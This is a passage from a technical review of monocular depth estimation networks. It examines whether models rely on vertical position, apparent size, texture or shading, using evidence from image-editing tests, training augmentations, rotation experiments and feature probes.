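Bae and colleagues trained networks on about 40,000 images from KITTI, whereas the latest depth models are trained on tens of millions, according to a survey by Liu and colleagues. The greater variety of images could make these models less dependent on particular textures, so the results for KITTI-trained networks may not apply to them.

Current models can still mistake a pattern on a flat surface for real depth. For *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that create an illusion of depth. All six models they tested, including Depth Anything V2, Depth Pro and Marigold, predicted relief that was not there. In one example, Depth Anything V2 correctly treated a painted road as flat when given the whole scene, but predicted obstacles when given only a crop around the painting.

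To measure false relief, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how sharply the predicted depth bends within the painted area. The score was about 861 for the illusions and 54 for versions of the images edited to remove them. Before scoring, they rescaled the depths in each area to a standard range, so a shallow ripple and a deep hole of the same form would score alike. The score therefore shows that the models predicted a false shape, but not its depth in centimetres.

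These failures are weak evidence of texture bias because street art of this kind imitates perspective and shading, so a model that is fooled by it may be using legitimate depth cues. In a tight crop, a real hole may be the more likely interpretation. The full photographs are a fairer test because the surroundings can reveal that the surface is flat. The results also do not fit a simple contrast between texture-biased convolutional networks and shape-biased transformers, since Depth Anything V2 has a transformer encoder.

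Line drawings are an extreme case, with almost no surface texture. *Reconstruction of a 3D wireframe from a single line drawing* (2026) claims that models such as Depth Anything V2 do not transfer directly to engineering drawings, because these lack the shading, texture and recognisable objects of photographs. This is plausible for current models, but the paper does not test it.

In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lack of texture causes errors in Depth Anything V2 Small, using indoor photographs from NYU. They grouped badly estimated pixels into regions and labelled each region with a likely cause. Regions labelled as textureless contained 65% of the grouped pixels, but pixels on walls and ceilings, which are often blank, were badly estimated less than half as often as pixels on other annotated surfaces.

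Ali and colleagues then added texture to the regions labeled textureless and to similar regions without that label. If a lack of texture had caused the errors, the labeled regions should have improved more, but they found no reliable difference. They caution that an edit may fail to remove the cause it targets. Added texture, for example, would supply a useful depth cue only if its grain became finer with distance, as it does on a real surface.

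## Whether training data or architecture causes the reliance

Van Dijk and de Croon found that four networks relied on vertical position, but they did not establish why. In the conclusion of their ICCV paper, they name two likely causes. KITTI's images may vary too little, which data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) could correct. Convolutional networks themselves may also be the cause, because they handle a shift of an object better than a change in its size. Van Dijk and de Croon also left open whether the networks could learn other cues if vertical position were no longer reliable.

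### What convolution makes easy

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. If a car moves 50 pixels, the filter's response also moves 50 pixels but otherwise stays the same. If the car appears half as large, the response changes, so the network has to learn different filters for large and small cars. This might make apparent size harder to learn than position.

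If large and small cars activate different filters, the pattern of activation carries information about the car's size, which weakens the argument that the architecture prevents the network from using size as a cue. A network that responded identically to cars of every size could not use that cue. MonoDepth gave sensible distances for cars pasted at a third of their original size, as long as their position changed to match, so it had learned to detect cars at many sizes.

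A convolutional layer treats every part of the image alike, so it provides no information about which row it is processing. If MonoDepth had worked this way throughout, moving the crop window by 30 pixels would have moved the whole depth map by 30 pixels, and the slope between true and estimated horizon shift would have been close to 1. The measured slope was 0.71, so MonoDepth must have had some access to absolute position in the image.

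### How a network can know the image row

Convolutional networks get information about position from the edges of the image. A filter three pixels wide needs a neighbour on each side, and at the border one is missing. Most networks fill the gap with zeros, which is called zero padding. On a row where every pixel has the value 1, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels outputs 0.67 at the border and 1 everywhere else. A second layer of the same kind outputs 0.56 at the border, 0.89 one pixel further in, and 1 beyond that. The border's effect spreads inwards with each layer, and a deep network has enough layers for it to reach the centre.

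Islam and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, trained a probe to predict each pixel's position from a network's features. The probe used no padding and could extract no noticeable position information without the features of a pretrained network. It did much better on features from VGG16, an image classifier, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed VGG16's zero padding. Adding one ring of zero padding to the probe improved its predictions, and a second ring improved them further.

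A probe shows only that the features contain position information. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network's output can also depend on it. They trained a network with a single convolutional layer to classify where in an image a patch lay. Global max pooling then kept only the strongest response and discarded its location, which should have made the task impossible, but the network classified the locations perfectly by exploiting the image boundary. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, found that position information helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

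These experiments did not involve depth, but Zhao and colleagues found a related limit when they gave a depth network the camera's pose. Their first attempt, three constant maps that repeated the roll, pitch and height at every pixel, worked less well than their map of distances to the floor and ceiling. They argue that this is because the effect of pose on depth varies across the image, which convolutions can account for only through artefacts at the border. The border may therefore give a depth network usable but imperfect information about position.

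A transformer gets position information more directly than a convolutional network. Self-attention by itself treats the patches of an image as an unordered set, so designers add a position embedding to each patch, a list of numbers that depends on where the patch lies. Both convolutional networks and transformers can therefore learn that a certain image row usually means a certain distance, so switching from convolution to self-attention does not remove this shortcut.

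### The 2019 tests on a transformer

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (Mortimer and Wünsche, 2023) repeated several of the 2019 tests on MonoDepth and a newer network, DPT-Hybrid. The work was presented as slides and an interactive blog post at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. DPT-Hybrid is only partly a transformer. A convolutional network, ResNet-50, extracts features from the image, transformer layers process these as patches, and a convolutional decoder produces the depth map.

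The first test used the same 1,862 combinations of object and scene and the same three conditions. DPT estimated distance accurately, even for the farther cars, when position and size changed together. When only size changed, neither network's estimate increased. MonoDepth relied more on position than DPT did, and DPT needed both cues for an accurate estimate.

Mortimer and Wünsche state on one slide that apparent size is not a depth cue for either network, but conclude in their blog post that the size of a known object contributes to DPT's accuracy. These statements seem to conflict, but they are compatible if size affects DPT's estimate only when position also changes. The evidence that DPT uses size is indirect, though, because it comes from the images with oversized cars, which may have disrupted DPT's estimates for other reasons.

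On the shifted crops, DPT's estimated horizon followed the true shift more closely than MonoDepth's. DPT also detected the pasted fridge when it had no shadow, and adding one made no noticeable difference. So although MonoDepth depends on a dark edge at the ground, not every depth network does.

The ground contact point still affected DPT's distance estimates. When Mortimer and Wünsche pasted only the bottom part of a car into the street, DPT gave it about the same distance as the whole car. When they pasted only the inner part, without the bottom, both networks placed it 2 to 4 metres farther away. Mortimer and Wünsche suggest this happened because the lowest visible edge was higher in the image. The formula for raised objects supports this explanation, since errors of 2 to 4 metres for a car 15 metres away correspond to an edge 19 to 35 centimetres above the road, a plausible height for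 the cut. Both networks also failed to detect the thin horizontal edge of a car's roof when it appeared alone.

### Why the comparison cannot separate the causes

DPT was trained on MIX 6, a combination of datasets from many different cameras, and then fine-tuned on KITTI, whereas MonoDepth was trained only on KITTI. *Global-Local Path Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation with Vertical CutDepth* (Kim, Ka and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of DPT's training set as 1.4 million images. Mortimer and Wünsche point out that the variety in DPT's training data could explain why it handles pitch and unusual objects better than MonoDepth, regardless of its architecture.

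| | Trained on KITTI alone | Trained on mixed datasets, then KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | MonoDepth | Not tested |
| Network with transformer layers | Not tested | DPT-Hybrid |

The networks differ in both architecture and training data, so any difference in the cues they rely on could come from either or both. Their supervision also differed, since MonoDepth learned from stereo pairs and DPT learned from depth labels. Liu and colleagues note that DPT's transformer encoder also started with weights pretrained on ImageNet.

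Testing a transformer trained only on KITTI would have helped to separate the effects of training data and architecture. Bae and colleagues had trained two such networks on KITTI video for their study of texture and shape bias, but they did not test them on pasted cars or shifted crops.

### Training on rotated views

Another approach is to keep the architecture fixed and change only the training images. If the network can handle camera tilt after training on varied camera angles, the architecture did not cause its earlier failure.

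In *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation of Untextured Indoor Rotated Scenes*, Keltjens, van Dijk and de Croon (2021) trained four copies of the same network on datasets that differed in camera rotation. The network was a version of MonoDepth with an added training loss for blank surfaces. They recorded the datasets by flying a simulated drone through an office building. The camera stayed level in one dataset, rolled in another, pitched in a third and did both in the fourth, with angles drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Each dataset had 18,000 stereo pairs for training and 2,000 for testing. They tested all four copies on level views and on views with both rotations.

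| Rotations in training | AbsRel, level test | AbsRel, rotated test | Within a factor of 1.25, level test | Within a factor of 1.25, rotated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.725 | 67.3% | 31.7% |
| Roll | 0.309 | 0.474 | 67.0% | 48.3% |
| Pitch | 0.313 | 0.346 | 67.5% | 61.1% |
| Pitch and roll | 0.305 | 0.320 | 67.9% | 67.4% |

The network trained only on level views had more than twice the error on rotated views. The copy trained on both level and rotated views did almost equally well on both tests, and its error stayed roughly constant over the whole range of angles. Adding rotated views to the training data did not increase the error on level views. All four copies were convolutional, so convolution does not force a network to rely on a fixed camera angle.

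Training on pitch helped more than training on roll. Keltjens and colleagues suggest that the network learns from pitch how vertical position changes as the camera tilts. Pitch also changes vertical position more than roll does. Pitching the camera by 10 degrees moves the horizon by about 0.18 times the focal length across the whole width of the image. Rolling it by 10 degrees moves each point on the horizon by about 0.18 times its distance from the centre, so with a 90-degree field of view the average shift is half as large.

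The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of cues. All the images come from a single route through one building, so the network had probably seen the test rooms in training and may have recognised some of them. The experiment also does not show how the network coped with rotation. It may have learned to locate the horizon and measure position relative to it, or it may have relied more on other cues. Keltjens and colleagues could have distinguished these two possibilities by inserting objects at the wrong size or position, as in the 2019 tests.

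With real photographs, researchers usually have to create rotated views from existing ones. Zhao and colleagues' method picks a small rotation, moves every pixel to where it would appear from the rotated camera, and recalculates its depth, because depth is measured along the camera's axis, which has turned. Where the original photo did not cover the new view, the method fills in mirrored pixels and leaves them out of the loss. Ordinary random cropping copies the depth values unchanged, which amounts to using a lens whose centre is off to one side. Zhao and colleagues found that cropping helped only when the crops were large. Repeating the photos that had rare camera angles made the network worse.

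### CutFlip: breaking the link between row and depth

Some researchers took the 2019 result as a flaw to correct. Shao, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *URCDC-Depth*, introduced an augmentation called CutFlip to push a network towards cues other than vertical position. It works as follows:

1. Leave the training image unchanged with a probability of one half.
2. Otherwise, choose a random row between 20% and 80% of the way down the image and cut the image there.
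3. Swap the two pieces, so that the lower piece is on top.
4. Cut and swap the depth map in the same way.

Every point keeps its depth but moves to another row, so nearby road can appear at the top of the image and distant buildings at the bottom. The image is not mirrored, despite the name.

CutFlip discourages a network from relying on an object's absolute row more than on its position relative to the horizon. In a KITTI image 376 rows high, suppose the horizon is at row 175 and a car touches the road at row 300. A cut at row 150 moves the horizon to row 25 and the contact point to row 150. The contact point is still 125 pixels below the horizon, so a network that located the horizon could still estimate depth from that distance. A cut at row 250 moves the contact point to row 50 and the horizon to row 301, and this method no longer works because the contact point is now above the horizon.

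Shao and colleagues added CutFlip to NeWCRFs, an existing depth network with a transformer encoder. On KITTI, AbsRel fell from 0.052 to 0.051, and the root-mean-square error fell from 2.129 to 2.056 metres. On NYU, AbsRel fell from 0.095 to 0.091. The gain on NYU was smaller when they added CutFlip to their complete method, which also trains a convolutional network alongside the transformer. AbsRel fell from 0.089 to 0.088 on NYU and from 0.051 to 0.050 on KITTI.

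Shao and colleagues also tried four other augmentations in place of CutFlip in the complete method. The one most similar to CutFlip was data grafting, from *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021), which joins pieces of two different images, also to reduce dependence on vertical position. With data grafting, AbsRel on KITTI was 0.051, the same as with no such augmentation. Shao and colleagues suspect that joining unrelated scenes makes learning harder.

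These results do not show that CutFlip changed which cues the network uses. The test images came from the same cameras as the training images, so vertical position was as reliable a cue as in training, and the more varied data from augmentation could by itself improve a network slightly. A direct check would be to run the pasted-car or shifted-crop tests on networks trained with and without CutFlip, which Shao and colleagues did not do.

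*Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) describes a similar attempt, a training method called Robust-Depth that crops and tiles images vertically so that the lower part of an image is not always close to the camera. The paper presents examples in which the network predicts steep changes in depth across walls more readily than earlier networks. It also reports that the network still misjudges large changes in distance and misses vehicles at night, and suggests more varied training data as a remedy.

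### Vertical CutDepth: making use of the same link

Kim and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the 2019 result, reasoning that an augmentation should preserve vertical position if it is so informative. They started from CutDepth, which covers a random rectangle of the training photo with the corresponding part of the true depth map, so the network receives a mixture of colours and depths. Their version, Vertical CutDepth, replaces the rectangle with a full-height strip.

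For an image W pixels wide, the strip's left edge l and width w are

**l = αW**

**w = max((W − αW) · β · p, 1)**

where α and β are random numbers between 0 and 1, and p sets the maximum width. If W is 576, α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and p is 0.75, the strip starts at column 144 and is 162 pixels wide. Within the strip, the network receives the true depth at every row from top to bottom, next to a photo of the same scene. Kim and colleagues applied this to a quarter of the training images.

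On NYU, their network had an AbsRel of 0.101 without the augmentation, 0.102 with ordinary CutDepth and 0.098 with Vertical CutDepth at p = 0.75. They claim this proves that using vertical features improves accuracy, but the gain depends on p. AbsRel was 0.102 at p = 0.25, 0.100 at 0.5 and 0.101 at 1, all close to the result without augmentation. The 0.003 improvement at the best of the four values could partly be chance.

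| Augmentation | Intended effect on the vertical cue | Test set | AbsRel without | AbsRel with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutFlip on NeWCRFs | Weaken it | KITTI | 0.052 | 0.051 |
| CutFlip on NeWCRFs | Weaken it | NYU | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Vertical CutDepth, p = 0.75 | Exploit it | NYU | 0.101 | 0.098 |

Two augmentations with opposite aims improved results on the same indoor benchmark by similar amounts. A lower AbsRel therefore cannot show whether a network has come to rely more or less on vertical position, and neither augmentation may have changed that reliance.

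### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

To separate the two causes, researchers would have to fill all four cells of the table above. They would train a convolutional network and a transformer of similar size on images from a fixed camera, then train fresh copies on images of the same scenes from cameras at varied heights and angles. They would have to keep the number of images, the loss and any pretraining the same, and repeat the training several times per cell to see how much the results vary by chance. Finally, they would run the 2019 tests on each network.

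If uniform data are the cause, both architectures should follow the image row after training with the fixed camera and correct for pitch after training with the varied cameras. If convolution is the cause, the convolutional network should follow the row in both cases. Training another pair of networks on scenes where apparent size indicates distance but vertical position does not would directly test whether size is harder for convolutional networks to learn. It would also answer van Dijk and de Croon's question about what happens when position becomes unreliable.

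No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done all of this. On the data side, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) came closest with *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, a study of camera roll in current models. They estimated the roll of 20,000 photographs from a large public collection and found that most were nearly level. They then fine-tuned a transformer-based network to imitate Depth Anything V2, changing only the training procedure. Rolling a camera about its axis moves the pixels but leaves their depths unchanged, so correct training examples are easy to produce by rotating an image and its depth map together.

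The table gives AbsRel averaged over five benchmarks, including KITTI and NYU, for increasing ranges of roll.

| Training | No roll | Up to 15° | Up to 45° | Up to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Images rotated by random angles | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| Rotations plus additional tasks | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.106 |

With ordinary training, error rose by 35% from level images to the widest range of roll. Random rotations reduced the rise to 14% but slightly increased error on level images. The additional tasks reduced the rise to 7% and eliminated the increase on level images. Four of them come from *DepthCues* and involve questions whose answers do not change when the image rotates, such as which of two objects is larger or whether a shadow belongs to an object. The other two concern the local shape of surfaces. After training,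 Tang and colleagues discarded the parts of the network that performed these tasks, so the same architecture produced the depth maps in all three rows.

The convolutional network that Keltjens and colleagues tested and a modern transformer were both sensitive to rotation after training on level images, and both became much less sensitive when the training changed. This is good evidence that training causes much of the sensitivity to camera angle. It is weaker evidence about why networks neglect apparent size, because neither experiment changed an object's size while holding its position fixed.

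Tang and colleagues' other results cannot establish the role of architecture. Marigold and GenPercept, which adapt image-generating diffusion models to depth estimation, lost more accuracy under roll than Depth Anything V2. Marigold's AbsRel rose from 0.130 to 0.200 over the full range, and Depth Anything V2's from 0.096 to 0.127. But these models also learned from different images, the same confound as in the comparison of MonoDepth with DPT.

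## What pixels and internal features reveal about cue use

The experiments so far edited images or changed the training, then recorded what happened to the depth map. Other researchers have looked for the pixels a network relies on in an ordinary photograph, or examined what its internal features contain. One of the earliest attempts, Hu, Zhang and Okatani's *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019), appeared a month before van Dijk and de Croon's preprint. Hu and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pixels from which a network can reproduce its own depth map.

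### The fewest pixels that reproduce a depth map

Let I be the photograph, N the depth network and M a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. Multiplying the photo by the mask, pixel by pixel, hides every pixel whose weight is 0. Hu and colleagues looked for the mask that minimises

**ℓ(N(I), N(I ⊗ M)) + λ · ΣM / n**

Here ℓ measures how much masking the photo changes the depth map. ΣM is the sum of the mask's weights and n is the number of pixels, so ΣM / n is roughly the share of the image that the mask keeps. λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. At λ = 5, hiding another 10% of the image lowers the second term by 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if ℓ rises by less than 0.5.

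Adjusting the mask directly for each photo gave noisy results that were hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues therefore froze the depth network and trained a second network to predict the mask from the photo. They applied the method to four convolutional depth networks.

The table gives the root-mean-square error of one of these networks on NYU, with each mask rounded to either keep or hide each pixel.

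| λ | Share of pixels kept | Error against measured depth |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 0.555 |
| 1 | 92.0% | 0.568 |
| 3 | 58.9% | 0.668 |
| 5 | 36.1% | 0.758 |
| 6 | 21.5% | 0.882 |

At λ = 5, the setting Hu and colleagues chose for their analysis, the mask kept more than a third of the image and the error was 37% higher than with the full photo. *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) overstates this result when it summarises it as accurate depth from only a small number of pixels.

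The depth network may also have received information beyond the kept pixels. The second network had access to the whole photo when it produced the mask, so the mask's shape could reveal the layout of the scene. For example, a hidden wall becomes a flat patch, but the outline of that patch can still show where the wall is.

### Edges, small objects and the vanishing point

Indoors, the masks kept many edges, though not always the strongest ones. In one room, the mask left out the sharp bottom edge of a cabinet and kept a fainter line where the cabinet met the wall. In another, it kept the very faint lines where a bed met the floor. Depth maps were less accurate when Hu and colleagues used an ordinary edge map as the mask, so the method had not selected pixels by contrast alone. The masks also kept the interiors of small objects such as chairs. They differed little between the four networks.

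In KITTI's street scenes, one mask kept a guard rail but left out the white line on the road, although both had strong edges. In every image, the masks highlighted the area around the vanishing point, where the edges of the road converge.

Hu and colleagues suggest two explanations for this. Distant points tend to produce large errors in metres, since a 10% error is 0.5 metres at a distance of 5 metres but 6 metres at 60. Training and the search for the mask would both then favour getting distant regions right. Alternatively, the vanishing point may matter because it helps reveal the scene's geometry.

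The position formula suggests that a network might also need the pixels around the vanishing point to correct for camera pitch, because on a flat road that point lies on the horizon. The four networks in the 2019 pasted-car experiment partly corrected for pitch. The mask cannot distinguish between these explanations because they all involve the same pixels.

The missing road line could also mean that the network relies on vertical position, because a network that estimates the road's depth from the image row hardly needs road markings. However, the method favours masks that leave out redundant information. If the guard rail and the white line both show how the road recedes, the mask can omit one of them, even if the network uses both in the full photo. Hu and colleagues also searched for the pixels whose removal would damage the depth map most, but this produced no useful masks.

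They conjecture that the masks fill in objects because the networks recognise them and use their sizes to judge distance. They did not test this by changing an object's size, and they acknowledge that the preference for small masks may be partly responsible. The training loss also seems to matter. When they trained the same architecture on NYU with different losses, penalising errors in the depth gradient made the masks highlight object surfaces more, and penalising errors in surface orientation as well made them highlight small objects more. The interiors of objects may therefore matter to a network because it is trained to predict their surfaces accurately, whether or not it uses the objects' sizes.

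### Six tasks for frozen features

A mask shows where useful information lies in the image. To test whether a network's features contain a particular kind of information, researchers use a probe. For the *DepthCues* benchmark, Danier and colleagues trained probes on the frozen features of 20 vision models, most of which had learned from images without depth labels.

| Cue | What the probe has to predict | Images |
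|---|---|---|
| Elevation (vertical position) | The horizon line | Photos rotated by up to 30 degrees |
| Light and shadow | Whether a given shadow belongs to a given object | Photos with outlined objects and shadows |
| Occlusion | Whether something partly hides an object | Photos with outlined objects |
| Perspective | The main vanishing point | Outdoor photos |
| Size | Which of two objects is larger in 3D | KITTI streets and indoor scenes |
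| Texture gradient | Which of two patches is nearer | Rendered flat surfaces with a pattern |

For the tasks about objects or patches, Danier and colleagues averaged the model's features over the relevant part of the image, which they selected with a mask. To compare two objects, they subtracted one average from the other. The probe was a small two-layer network. The horizon and the vanishing point depend on the whole image, so for these tasks they used a probe with attention to combine features from across the image. They tried four layers of each model, chose the one that performed best on validation images, and trained the final probe five times.

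The masks could make a task too easy by revealing where the objects are. To check for this, the researchers replaced the model's features with each pixel's row and column, so that averaging over a mask gave only the object's central position. This baseline shows how well a probe can score from location alone. They also flipped the rendered surfaces at random, because otherwise the higher patch would always be farther away. For comparison, they trained small networks from scratch on each task and tried a sample of the tasks themselves, scoring about 95%.

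The table gives scores in percent for seven of the models. The last column is the share of NYU pixels where a linear probe on the same frozen model predicts depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value. For shadow, occlusion, size and texture gradient, guessing would score about 50%. For elevation and perspective, the score is the share of predictions close enough to the correct answer.

| Model | Elevation | Shadow | Occlusion | Perspective | Size | Texture gradient | Depth on NYU |
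|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 27.6 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 44.2 |
| CroCo | 56.6 | 78.3 | 69.2 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 92.4 | 68.0 |
| MiDaS | 71.0 | 77.7 | 74.0 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 93.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 | 74.6 |
| DUSt3R | 74.7 | 76.8 | 76.0 | 95.5 | 80.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| DINOv2 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 94.5 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 87.8 |
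| Depth Anything V2 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 96.9 | 83.5 | 90.0 | 94.1 |

CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, had the lowest average score of all 20 models. Depth Anything V2, a depth model, had the highest, followed by DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images. But MiDaS, an earlier depth model, had a lower average than several models never trained on depth.

CroCo and DUSt3R were trained on several views of the same scene and did especially well on texture gradient. Danier and colleagues suggest that comparing views forces a model to use fine surface detail.

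Depth Anything V2 builds on DINOv2, so comparing their scores gives a rough idea of what depth training adds. Depth Anything V2 scored 9.7 percentage points higher on texture gradient and 4.6 higher on elevation, but no higher on size. Depth training therefore seems to have made the horizon easier to recover from the features, but not the relative sizes of objects. This is compatible with a greater reliance on vertical position, but DINOv2's features may already have contained enough information about object sizes for depth estimation.

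### Correlation with depth accuracy

Models with higher cue scores also tended to predict depth more accurately. Across all 20 models, the rank correlation between cue score and depth accuracy on NYU, calculated from the published scores, is 0.89 for size, 0.87 for elevation and 0.73 for texture gradient. Danier and colleagues conclude that models may use such cues to infer depth.

The correlations would also be high if better models had better features for many purposes. Danier and colleagues found a low correlation between the cue scores and ImageNet classification accuracy, which counts against that explanation. But their classification test left out the class token, a summary of the whole image that some models rely on for this task. CLIP scored only 0.59% as a result, so a low classification score does not always mean poor features.

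To test whether teaching a model the cues improves its depth estimates, they then fine-tuned DINOv2 and CLIP on all six tasks together and trained linear depth probes on the resulting features. They used NYU and DIW. DIW is a set of photos in which people have judged which of two points is nearer, and its score is the rate of disagreement with those judgements, so lower is better.

| Features given to the depth probe | DINOv2, NYU accuracy | DINOv2, DIW disagreement | CLIP, NYU accuracy | CLIP, DIW disagreement |
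|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.78% | 11.99% | 43.78% | 35.25% |
| Fine-tuned on the cues | 87.06% | 11.95% | 43.59% | 35.45% |
| Original plus random noise | 87.56% | 12.20% | 43.38% | 35.39% |
| Original plus fine-tuned | 88.46% | 11.72% | 44.32% | 33.53% |

The fine-tuned features alone gave slightly worse results on NYU. Accuracy improved only when the probe received both the original and the fine-tuned features, and the gain for DINOv2 was 0.68 percentage points. Danier and colleagues attribute the need for both to the small size and limited variety of the fine-tuning data. DIW is the fairer test, because some of the images for the size task also come from NYU.

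The comparison with random noise shows that the probe's larger number of inputs does not explain the gain. However, fine-tuning on an unrelated task might also have produced useful extra features, and the researchers did not test this. They also taught all six cues at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one cue.

### Why a readable size cue does not show that depth depends on it

In the size task, a probe predicts which of two objects is larger in 3D. That depends on the true height H in the size formula, Z = fH / h, whereas the cue is the apparent size h. A probe could often predict the answer from the objects' identities, since a van is usually larger than a car, without using their apparent size.

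The information could also flow in the opposite direction. Rearranging the formula gives

**H = hZ / f**

so a network that already has an estimate of depth can work out an object's true height from its apparent size. In the earlier example with KITTI's camera, a car 15 metres away is 72.2 pixels tall and touches the road 79.4 pixels below the horizon. Suppose a van is 64.9 pixels tall and touches the road 59.5 pixels below the horizon. Vertical position alone puts the car at 15 metres and the van at 20. The formula then gives heights of 1.5 and 1.8 metres, so the van is taller even though it looks smaller. A network that never used size to estimate distance could therefore still have features that let a probe pass this test.

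The task is not trivial, even for the best models. Danier and colleagues describe a photo in which all of the top five models judged a car to be larger than a van. But even a perfect score would not establish whether the depth map depends on size. To test that, researchers would have to alter the size information inside the network and check whether the predicted distances change.

The result also depends on the type of probe. On the shadow task, linear probes did little better than chance with features from DINOv2 and Depth Anything V2, while two-layer probes scored about 84%. The features contained the information, but not in a form that a linear probe could use. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a cue is missing from the features.

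### Checking depth maps against the cues

Theiner, Nommensen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Results of Depth Estimation Models with Monocular Criteria*, worked from the finished depth map and ignored the internal features. They wrote four rules, each of which uses one cue to predict which of two points is nearer:

- **Relative height:** the point lower in the image is nearer.
- **Linear perspective:** a separate network detects flat surfaces and their orientation, which gives the depth order of points on the same surface.
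- **Occlusion:** another network finds the boundaries where one object hides another, and the point on the hiding object is nearer.
- **Usual size:** the apparent sizes of two recognised objects, together with the typical real sizes of their classes, show which is probably nearer.

The size rule uses area. If an object at depth z covers *a* pixels, its real area is about z²a / f², where f is the focal length in pixels. If two chairs have the same real area and one covers four times as many pixels as the other, it is half as far away.

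Theiner and colleagues took 1,000 images from each of KITTI, NYU and HRWSI, and sampled 32 pairs of points per image for each rule that applied. They discarded pairs for which the rule contradicted the measured depth, then checked whether three MiDaS models, all trained on mixed datasets, ordered the remaining pairs correctly.

The models got some of these pairs wrong, and their accuracy varied from image to image. The rules did about as well as the models or slightly worse. Only the occlusion rule on KITTI did no better than guessing. Relative height was a strong cue, especially outdoors.

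A violation in this test is a depth error where the cue would have given the right answer, whether or not the model represented the cue. The probes in *DepthCues* can help determine whether it did, because they can find information about the cue in the features even when the depth map is wrong. But neither method shows that an accurate depth map depended on a particular cue. If the nearer of two cars is both lower in the image and larger, a model can satisfy the height and size rules while using only one of those cues.

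Discarding the pairs for which a rule was wrong also removes some of the most informative cases. A toy car on the road would violate the usual-size rule, because it looks like a distant car but is close to the camera. If a network relied on the size cue there, this check could not detect the resulting error. The method is better suited to finding mistakes that a person can understand, which is how Theiner and colleagues propose to use it.

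### The depth features of DINOv2

The probes in *DepthCues* tested for cues that the researchers had chosen in advance. *Into the Rabbit Hull* instead started with a dictionary of 32,000 features learned from DINOv2 and examined which of them matter for depth. DINOv2 describes each small patch of an image with 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components, expressed each patch's numbers as a combination of about eight features from the dictionary. These combinations accounted for more than 88% of the variation in DINOv2's output.

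A linear depth probe gives each feature a fixed weight, so a feature's average contribution to the predicted depth is its average activation times that weight. For example, a feature with an average activation of 0.2 and a weight of 3 adds an average of 0.6 to the prediction.

The researchers then edited images in five ways and recorded how the features most relevant to depth responded. They blurred small areas with a median filter to suppress shadows, blurred the whole image to remove fine detail, and applied a high-pass filter to bring out geometric patterns. They also enhanced edges to preserve contours and warped the image to distort its perspective. The features formed three main groups.

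| Group | Edits that changed the features most | What the features respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Projective geometry | Warping and high-pass filtering | Converging lines and perspective |
| Shadow | Median filtering | Soft changes in lighting and cast shadows |
| Local frequency | Blurring and median filtering | Abrupt changes between fine detail and smooth areas |

The groups are not sharply separated. Many features responded to more than one kind of edit, and median filtering affected both the shadow and frequency groups because it removes fine texture as well as shadows. The researchers also relied on example images to decide what each group represented.

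The frequency group responds to abrupt changes in detail, such as the transition from a sharp object to a blurred background, while a texture gradient is a gradual change across one surface. DINOv2 can therefore have frequency features that are useful for depth and still score lower than several other models on the texture-gradient task.

No group corresponds to vertical position or apparent size, but this is not evidence that DINOv2 lacks those cues. None of the five edits was designed to move an object up or down or change its size, so the experiment was poorly suited to finding such features. The dictionary does contain three features that are active throughout the dataset and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. A depth probe could use them to learn that the bottom of a photo is usually close to the camera.

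Another result from the same work suggests that a map of where a feature is active may not show which cue the feature depends on. Some features important for recognising a rabbit were active everywhere except on the rabbit. Hiding parts of the image showed that these features depended mainly on the rabbit. A depth feature that is active on a patch of road might likewise depend on something elsewhere in the picture.

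The scores for the five edits also measure change in the features, not in the depth map, so they do not show how much a depth estimate relies on each group. The shadow group warrants some caution because *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* found that current depth models are relatively robust to changes in lighting.

### A network with separate branches

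Instead of looking for cues inside an ordinary network, developers can build a network that keeps different kinds of visual information apart. Ul Abidin, Dimas and Iakovidis (2026), in *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation*, split each image into four components. Two contain colour differences, one between red and green and the other between blue and yellow. The light-dark component is a smoothed version of the brightness, and the coarse-fine component contains only its fine detail. Each component goes into its own convolutional branch, which predicts a complete map of inverse depth. The final map is a weighted average of the four:

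**d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄**

To set the weights, Ul Abidin and colleagues first trained the network with equal weights, then removed one branch at a time and measured how much the combined map changed. They used the softmax function to convert these changes into weights that add up to 1, then trained the final network with those weights fixed.

The table shows their results on KITTI. The last column is the softmax of the published relative changes, so it gives the actual weights only if the researchers used those values to set them.

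| Component | AbsRel when trained alone | Relative change when removed | Mean absolute change when removed | Calculated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-fine | 0.126 | 0.379 | 2.242 | 27% |
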